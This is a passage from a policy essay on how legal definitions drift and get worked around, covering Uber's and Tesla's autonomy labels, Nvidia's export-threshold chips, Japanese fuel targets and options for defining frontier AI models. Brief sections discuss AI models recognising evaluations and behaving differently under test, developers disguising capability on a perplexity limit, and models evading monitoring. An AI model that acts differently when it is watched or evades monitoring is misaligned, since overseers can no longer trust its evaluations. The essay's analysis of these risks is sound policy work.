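- **Level 2:** the car controls both, and the person must watch the road throughout.
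- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself in some conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without help.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself wherever a person could.

SAE's levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the software drives. A manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends people to use the system. A system is Level 2 if the manufacturer requires constant supervision, however well it drives, and a mediocre system could be Level 4. SAE's standard advises against the word "autonomous" because people use it in too many senses.

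California's 2012 statute defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and excludes driver-assistance systems that can't do this. Companies that wanted to test autonomous vehicles on public roads needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They also had to report collisions and publish a yearly count of "disengagements", the occasions when a test driver had to take over or the system gave up control.

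#### Uber's reading

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in modified Volvos without a permit. An employee sat behind the wheel of each one. Uber argued that its cars, like a Tesla using Autopilot, were not autonomous vehicles under the statute because they could not drive without somebody monitoring them.

The text gives the argument some support, because if the cars needed a person to monitor them, they lacked the capability that the definition requires. But the DMV's testing rules required a trained driver in every test car, so if a supervised car was not autonomous, the permit scheme for supervised testing would have applied to nobody. The DMV interpreted "capability" as referring to the technology under test, whether or not a person was watching it, and about twenty other companies had obtained permits on that understanding.

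The dispute ended after a week, when the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars on 21 December. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit, and returned to California with a permit in March 2017. In March 2018, one of its test cars in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while the employee responsible for watching the road was looking at a phone. The crash shows that having a person in the driver's seat, which was supposed to take the cars outside the definition, did not remove the danger the rule was meant to control. A Californian permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death, however.

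California fixed the wording in regulations that took effect in April 2018. Uber had argued that its cars fell outside the law because a person supervised them, but the regulations define an autonomous test vehicle as one whose technology performs the driving task and still requires continuous human supervision. They also tie the category to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5.

#### Tesla's two labels

The fix left a different gap, because a system's SAE level depends on what the manufacturer says it is meant to do. Tesla has sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, but in letters to the DMV that became public in 2021, it classed the software's city-driving feature as Level 2. Tesla therefore needed no testing permit for the feature and did not have to publish disengagement figures for the customers who tried it on public roads.

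The classification was defensible, since Tesla told drivers to stay attentive and the software did need supervision. The marketing was harder to defend, because Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A buyer could reasonably have read that as describing Level 4.

In July 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising, but didn't challenge the Level 2 classification. That same year, the state's legislature passed a law that bars manufacturers from naming or marketing a partly automated feature in a way that suggests full autonomy. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state unless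 it stopped misusing the term "Autopilot". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and its licence would not be suspended.

The outcome was fairly good for buyers, but it came more than nine years after Tesla started selling the package and dealt only with the advertising. The supervised system still falls outside the testing rules, no matter how well it drives or how inattentive its users are in practice.

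The obvious counterpart in AI safety frameworks is "autonomy." Uber's argument resembles a loophole in the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, which a company might avoid by having one employee give approval. AI companies also face a temptation to use two labels, as Tesla did, by advertising an agent that works alone for days while telling a regulator that it has no long-range autonomy. California left the technical classification alone in its remedy for Tesla, and it later took a similar approach when it sued OpenAI under general laws.

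But AI developers have no common scale like SAE's. The DMV could also see Uber's cars on the street and cancel their registrations, while an agent running inside a company's own data centre is out of public view and has no registration to cancel. Most importantly, a car has one driver's seat, so it is at least clear who is supposed to be watching, whereas a person who "supervises" several hundred agents may not be watching any of them at a given moment.

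### Advanced chips

"Advanced" has no fixed meaning for a chip. A chip's value for AI depends on how fast it calculates, exchanges data with neighbouring chips and reads its memory. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a processing score of 4,800. The score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

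312 × 16 = 4,992

Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The drafters had evidently written the test around it.

Because the rule joined the conditions with "and", a chip that missed either one could be exported. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, creating the H800. Nvidia openly described the A800 as meeting the government's test, so its motive was clear. The slower links made the chip worse, and Nvidia kept selling the faster version elsewhere.

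| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Controlled under the October 2022 test? | Score per square millimetre | Controlled under the October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | 6.0 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | 19.4 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | 2.9 | No |

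The slower links were a drawback, but engineers could work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It reserved part of each chip's processing capacity for managing communication and scheduled the work so that the chips could calculate and transfer data at the same time. DeepSeek later built R1 on V3.

#### A new test and a new chip

The Commerce Department replaced the test in October 2023. It dropped link speed and controlled any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a buyer could not assemble the same computing power from many small chips. A chip scoring 1,600 or more was fully controlled if its density was at least 5.92. Weaker restrictions covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density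 of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

The department fixed the problem thoroughly by replacing the metric within a year. If it had only raised or lowered the limit on link speed, Nvidia would have chosen a different speed. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under both thresholds in the new test, with a score of 2,368 against 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2. It calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed. But neither number measured memory, and the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the original H100. It also kept the full-speed links. Running a model usually involves more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was good for that work even though it was poor for training. It became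 more valuable as reasoning models spread in late 2024.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, under the next administration, when it told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Naming a product and its equivalents made it harder for companies to design chips that fell just below a numerical limit.

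The politics changed before anyone could see how well that worked. In July 2025 officials said they would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider, case by case, exports to China of chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, with a score of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 export limit. The definition of a controlled chip hardly changed, but the consequence of meeting it did, and such a change can make a term as ineffective as redesigning chips to fall outside it.

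Training-compute thresholds are the closest AI counterpart to the chip limits, because both use a technical quantity as a proxy for dangerous capability. Some AI rules, such as the final version of SB 1047 and SB 53's test for large developers, apply only when two conditions are met. A company can escape such a rule by avoiding whichever condition is easier to avoid, as Nvidia did with link speed.

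Changes made in response to a legal threshold are harder to detect in AI models than in chips. Anyone could compare Nvidia's specifications for the A100 and the A800 and see what had changed. But developers mostly keep their training compute private, and a distilled model might have looked the same if the law had never existed.

### The weight of Japanese cars

Weight has the plainest meaning of any term here, since a car's weight is whatever the scales show. Japanese regulators based fuel-economy targets on weight because heavier cars burn more fuel. A single target would have been easy for makers of small cars and nearly impossible for makers of large ones, so Japan set targets that got easier in steps as weight increased.

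Under the targets for 2015, a car weighing between 1,081 and 1,195 kilograms had to travel 18.7 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while one weighing between 1,196 and 1,310 kilograms had to travel only 17.2. A manufacturer could add 6 kilograms, or half a per cent, to a 1,190-kilogram car and cut the car's target by 8 per cent.

Economists call this attribute-based regulation, because a firm's duty depends on an attribute that the rule isn't meant to change. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) tested whether manufacturers had responded by making cars heavier. It used official data on new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, typically covering more than a thousand model configurations a year.

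Ito and Sallee looked for bunching, as economists do in tax data. If weight had no legal importance, the number of models should rise and fall smoothly from one weight to the next. They estimated that smooth curve from cars well away from the cut-offs, compared it with the actual distribution, and found large spikes just above the cut-offs. When Japan changed its schedule during the period, the spikes moved to the new cut-offs. This is strong evidence that the schedule caused the spikes, because buyers had no reason to start preferring cars of exactly those weights at that time.

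The policy made about 10 per cent of vehicles heavier, by an average of about 110 kilograms. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated the resulting harm at about $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year across the whole market, mainly because heavier cars are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Those figures imply roughly 470,000 affected cars a year, close to a tenth of the Japanese market, which is consistent with the estimate from bunching.

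A second policy change let Ito and Sallee study the same manufacturers' choices more closely. After 2008 the government offered an incentive for each car that beat the fuel-economy target for its weight. A manufacturer could qualify by improving a car's fuel economy, making the car heavier so that its target fell, or both. A summary of the working paper calls this policy "double notched" because a car's fuel economy and weight together determine whether it qualifies. Ito and Sallee followed models through their redesigns, comparing cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, and used the manufacturers' choices to estimate what each kind of change cost.

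They left room for regulators to take weight into account. Easier targets for heavy cars spread the cost of compliance more evenly, which can save money overall if companies can't trade credits. That benefit has to be set against the extra weight the targets encourage, and a regulator who ignores the extra weight will overestimate how much fuel the rule saves.

Japan's fuel-economy targets for 2030 replace the steps with a smooth curve. At around 1,200 kilograms, an extra 10 kilograms now lowers the target by about 0.07 kilometres per litre, whereas crossing the old cut-off lowered it by 1.5. This removed the bunching, because manufacturers no longer have a reason to aim for a particular weight. But they still gain slightly from every added kilogram, because heavier cars still get lower targets.

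Among AI rules, the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act work most like vehicle weight, a secondary attribute that determines how strict the duties are. A compute threshold also changes duties abruptly, but the incentive is reversed, since a developer gains by staying just below the threshold and a Japanese carmaker gained by going just above one. Increasing duties gradually with compute would remove the reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Such a schedule is harder to write because publishing a safety framework is a yes-or-no requirement, while a fuel target can fall by 0.07.

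Fuel economy is also easier to measure than AI capability. Japanese officials could measure both a car's weight, the secondary attribute, and its fuel economy, which a laboratory test gives to a decimal place. If weight had worked badly, they could have dropped it and regulated fuel economy alone. Capability has no agreed unit, so a regulator who stopped using compute would have no equally simple measurement to use instead.

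Ito and Sallee also had data on thousands of vehicle configurations, so a spike at one weight couldn't plausibly be chance, and they could measure the distortion without seeing any internal memos. There may never be enough AI models near a compute threshold to repeat the study.

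## Which ways of writing a definition keep it from drifting?

The US Commerce Department took a year to replace its first chip test, and Japan kept its stepped fuel-economy targets until it wrote the rules for 2030. In both cases, officials revised a definition after companies had learned where its limits were. Drafters of AI rules can prepare for this by deciding who may change a definition, what evidence counts, and what happens to a company that works around it.

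### Scheduled revision

SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, but it also requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence each year and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of frontier developer. The first report is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of official reports. In August 2026, the entry listed no report as filed.

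The department can only advise, and the Reason Foundation leaves open whether it can persuade the legislature to act each time. Even if the legislature acts promptly, an ordinary Californian statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the evidence behind it would be about a year old. The foundation cites an estimate that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about 40 per cent in a year, or by about 80 per cent on the fastest of the estimates that Epoch AI cites. The vetoed *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the bill's definition every year by regulation.

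The European Commission has more power because it can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In California, nothing changes unless legislators act. This difference probably matters more than how often the reviews take place.

A US federal agency would be slower than the Commission. It must normally publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days. This process takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, and White House review of economically significant rules usually adds several more months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving steps. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department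 did in October 2023 when it skipped the 30-day wait for a chip rule.

Congress would also have to carefully describe an agency's power to redefine a term. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the statute must grant that power explicitly. But if it lets the agency change only the compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a good one. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s caused problems by keeping an obsolete metric.

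Drafters can avoid the wait by writing the adjustment into the law as a formula. If the October 2023 threshold had halved every 16 months, it would have fallen to about 1.9 × 10^25 by December 2026. The change would not have needed a vote, but the drafters would have had to choose the rate in 2023. At the fastest rate Epoch estimated, the threshold would have fallen below 10^24 and covered many ordinary models.

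Every kind of revision also needs data on models just below the threshold, but SB 53 doesn't require their developers to report any. California's reviewers may therefore have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, such as McCandlish's statement about Claude.

### Presumptions that either side can challenge

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, it designates the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

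The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the size, benchmark results and user numbers that earlier proposals relied on, as well as the kinds of input and output the model handles, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Under one criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

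The EU has tried the same method on large online platforms. Its Digital Markets Act presumes that a platform is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds certain thresholds for company size and users, but the European Commission has departed from those thresholds in both directions. In September 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gatekeeper services even though they exceeded the thresholds. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, which had fallen short of them.

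But the iPadOS investigation took nearly eight months, and an AI model can go from the best to second-rate in that time. The Commission also has to notice a model below the threshold before it can designate it, because only providers above the threshold must notify the Commission. The method therefore corrects a threshold that is too low more easily than one that is too high, which is a good reason to set the number low.

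### Comparing a model with the best

A relative definition has no number that can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues use one that covers systems no more than a year behind the best. Suppose the best model scored 150 on some agreed scale a year ago and the best scores 165 today. Every model that scores at least 150 now counts as frontier, and next year the threshold will rise to 165 without an amendment.

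A definition that compares a model with the best current models keeps up with the frontier but is a poor measure of danger. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the best models and no longer covered. A developer also can't be sure before training whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals release. Somebody also has to maintain the scale used to compare models.

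The definition must also specify whether unreleased models count. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, describes three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If a regulator set the bar by the best internal model, the bar would be higher, so fewer models would be covered, and outsiders couldn't work out where it was. Comparing every model, released or not, with the best released one avoids both problems.

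*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a related option, defining the frontier by what regulators don't yet know. American chemicals law takes a similar approach. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is "new" and needs clearance first. By analogy, an AI model would count as frontier until officials understood its abilities and risks.

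The chemicals law also shows how a definition can go wrong. When the list began in the late 1970s, about 62,000 substances went onto it because companies were already making them, and nobody had properly tested most of them. "Existing" came to mean familiar to industry, whether or not a substance was understood or safe. An AI version would need an official to certify that a model was understood, and separate rules for models that officials understood to be dangerous.

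### Regulating the company

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the model is the wrong thing to define. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also notes that thresholds written before reasoning models existed would have missed those models, although they were "plainly at the frontier". Developers already update a model's weights almost weekly, and if models begin to learn continuously, it may be impossible to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

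Ball would regulate the company instead, including all its models, its internal use of them, its research practices and its security. Companies change more slowly than models, and an accountant can check what a company spends on research. A leading laboratory would also have little reason to cut its research budget below the threshold just to avoid regulation.

Existing proposals only partly base their definitions on a developer's finances. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act sort developers by revenue or spending, but only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. Michigan's H.B. 4668 comes closer to a purely financial definition because it has no threshold in computing operations and is based on what a developer spends on compute, in total and on each model.

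The most serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model, as California's legislature acknowledged in the findings that AGORA reproduces. Ball's own figures strengthen the objection. He expects the cost of an expensive capability to fall about tenfold within roughly a year, so a $10 million project might produce what only a $1 billion project could two years earlier.

Ball answers that governance can't control all AI development and should aim for "a modicum of order". Dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the leading firms, so watching those firms shows society what others will soon have. This early warning is a good reason to regulate the leaders first, but it is useful only if somebody can act on it, and it doesn't help much once the abilities have spread.

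A company-based rule also has to say, eventually, which models need which tests. Google makes spam filters as well as Gemini, and testing all its models for weapons knowledge would waste a great deal of effort. Company-level duties suit security, internal deployment and whistleblowing better, because these don't belong to any one model. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, recommend auditing the whole organisation because each part can look safe in isolation while the company as a whole is not.

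### Tests set by a public body

A regulator can also test for the dangerous ability itself. President Trump's June 2026 order does this for cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark. This method should stay closest to the target concept. If algorithms improve and a model trained with little compute learns to break into hardened systems, the test will still cover it.

A definition based on test results works only once there is a model to test, so it can govern a model's release but not the decision to start training it. It also covers only the dangers that somebody has written a test for, and the tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to get a particular result, but it also prevents developers from planning and outsiders from checking how the government applies the rule.

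A product can also behave differently during a test. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become still more aware of evaluations. A low score would then be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, and the public body would need the developer's help to find out more.

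### Clauses against avoidance

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers used to avoid the report by splitting their money into smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress kept the threshold but made it a crime to break up a transaction for that purpose, even if the money was honestly earned.

Proving the purpose was difficult. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

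The Digital Markets Act has a similar clause, which forbids platforms from splitting up their services to escape its thresholds. SB 53 has no such clause for training runs. Such a clause could forbid developers from dividing training between companies, or between a hidden teacher model and its student, to stay below 10^26 operations. That would cover some of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

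The rule would cover these techniques only if officials could prove that a developer used them to stay below the threshold. Most of them also save money or improve the product, so a developer could nearly always point to a commercial reason. Regulators also have no record of training runs below the threshold, whereas banks keep a record of every deposit.

Clauses that ignore motive are easier to enforce. SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates to a developer's own, so moving sales to a subsidiary doesn't lower the developer's counted revenue, whatever the reason for the move. Its rule that fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute also applies regardless of motive. But each such clause closes only the loophole its drafters thought of.

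A purpose clause, which states what the law is for, can guide a court when a word is vague. If a company with a hundred million users called its release an "evaluation" to avoid SB 53's definition of deployment, a judge could ask whether that reading defeats the law's aim of transparency. But a purpose clause is unlikely to help with a number, because a court won't read "greater than 10^26" to include 4 × 10^25.

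### Naming a decider

When a term is too vague to measure, a drafter can name somebody to decide when it applies. Microsoft and OpenAI tried this with artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the partnership the companies began in 2019, Microsoft's rights covered only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

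A declaration could therefore have cost Microsoft access to the most valuable technology in the partnership, on the word of the other party's board. The companies changed the arrangement several times:

| Date | Who or what would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as The Information reported in December 2024 | Whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | The same rights |
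| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to verification by an independent panel of experts | Revenue sharing and access to research methods, but no longer Microsoft's rights to models and products, which run to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for the payments | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue to 2030 whatever its technology achieves |

The profit test replaced a vague idea with a measurable but poor proxy, since a company could make $100 billion from a very good search engine. The expert panel was a better solution, because its members would presumably have had less to gain from the answer. By then, though, the companies had already begun to remove the consequences of meeting the definition, so the clause lost most of its force before anybody had applied it, even though the charter's definition stayed the same.

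A provision that names who decides whether a definition applies should last longer in a statute than in a contract, if the decider is independent of the companies and has a deadline. Two companies can privately renegotiate a contract when a term becomes inconvenient to both, but a developer can't do that with a statute. Under the AI Act, the European Commission is the decider. SB 53 doesn't name one, so if a Californian developer and the Attorney General disagree about whether a model is covered, only a lawsuit can settle it.

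### A new yardstick: perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This measure might avoid some of the problems with compute.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

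Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

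Perplexity has an advantage over compute in a rule that has to resist drift. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same compute, the compute total stays the same, but the model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, falls. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but takes less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

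On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders made a broader version of the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The limits could also loosen as human abilities grow. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model would help raise the limit on the next.

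#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the drawbacks and the figures.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o got 127 on Anthropic's overall capability score and o1 got 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model.

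Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in OpenAI's own data, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict more today than it would have in 2024. Nobody knows how long that will last.

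Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but a milder version could be enough to hide progress. If a model gave a probability of 1 in 10^43 to a token that makes up one-thousandth of the text, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. That increase would hide nearly eight months of progress at OpenAI's present pace, and most users would never notice the change to the model.

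His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, the rule would miss some risky models and also encourage developers to make models in a riskier way.

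Loss per token is also hard to compare across laboratories. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second appears to have crossed a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. The laboratories would also need the same test text, since OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily.

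According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had anticipated part of the criticism by naming four difficulties himself, including comparison across laboratories and progress outside pretraining, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. They conclude that a limit would still be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and companies could amend it later. But they warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using, so capabilities could jump if somebody relaxed or broke it.

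Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but each is harder to measure. The overall capability score in his examples is Anthropic's own, and the company has relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. His criticism of perplexity is right, but a regulator couldn't yet use his alternatives to set a limit that an outsider could check.

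### One model under each method

Suppose a company with billions in revenue and AI spending trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model matches the best public models on most tests and can break into hardened software. The table also shows what would happen if a start-up that spends $50 million a year had made it, and if it were still in use after the best models had moved two years ahead.

| Method and rule | The large company's model | The same model from a start-up | The same model two years behind |
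|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold: SB 53 | Not caught, at 40 per cent of the threshold | Not caught | Not caught |
| Scheduled revision: SB 53's yearly review | Not before 2028 on the ordinary timetable, and then only if the new threshold is low enough | Same | Same |
| Automatic formula: 10^26 in October 2023, halving every 16 months | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Rebuttable presumption: EU AI Act | Caught, at four times the threshold | Caught | Caught, but the provider could ask the Commission to reconsider |
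| Relative definition: within a year of the best | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Company spending: Michigan's H.B. 4668 | Caught, if the compute cost over $5 million | Not caught | Caught, if the bill keeps covering older models |
| Public test: the White House cyber benchmark | Caught, if the company volunteers and the score is high enough | Same | Same |
| Anti-avoidance clause added to SB 53 | Caught only if officials can prove that the company chose the size to escape the law | Same | Same |
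| Named decider with power to designate | Caught, if the official knows about the model and acts | Same | Same |
| Perplexity limit | Unknown, because the ability may come from reinforcement learning | Same | Same |

The EU's presumption does best among the rules already in force, partly because its threshold is ten times lower. At 10^26, it would also miss this model unless the Commission designated it. The relative definition and the spending rule fail in different cases, so a law that required a model to meet only one of them would cover all three versions of the model, while a law that required both would cover only the first.

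### Certainty, discretion and fit

Companies want to know which duties a training run will bring before they spend $50 million on it, and a fixed number lets them work that out. It also limits what officials can do, which protects companies from a hostile regulator and the public from a negligent one. But the number is a poor measure of risk, and it gets worse every year it stays the same.

Designation by an official has nearly the opposite qualities. It can adapt as the danger changes, but a developer may learn only after training that its model is covered, and the result depends on who holds the office. In the gain-of-function reviews of 2025, the list of suspect projects changed when a senior official overruled the scientific staff, although the definition's wording stayed the same. A capability test reduces discretion when the decision is made, but only by moving it to the people who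 write the test and set the pass mark.

The trade-off is less severe if different duties have different triggers. A notice to a regulator takes little work, so a low compute threshold could trigger it with little burden on the many developers whose models turn out to be safe. These notices would also supply the data on smaller models that California's yearly review now lacks. More demanding duties, such as outside testing or a delay before release, could depend on a capability test or on designation under published criteria, with a deadline for the decision. Security and whistleblower rules could apply to the whole company. The start-up in the table would then file a short form, so officials would at least know its model existed.

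Such a law would still rely on officials to use their powers, which can loosen a definition as well as tighten it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let an official raise the compute threshold but never lower it. A legislature more worried about missing dangerous models could instead let the regulator lower the threshold on its own but require a vote to raise it.
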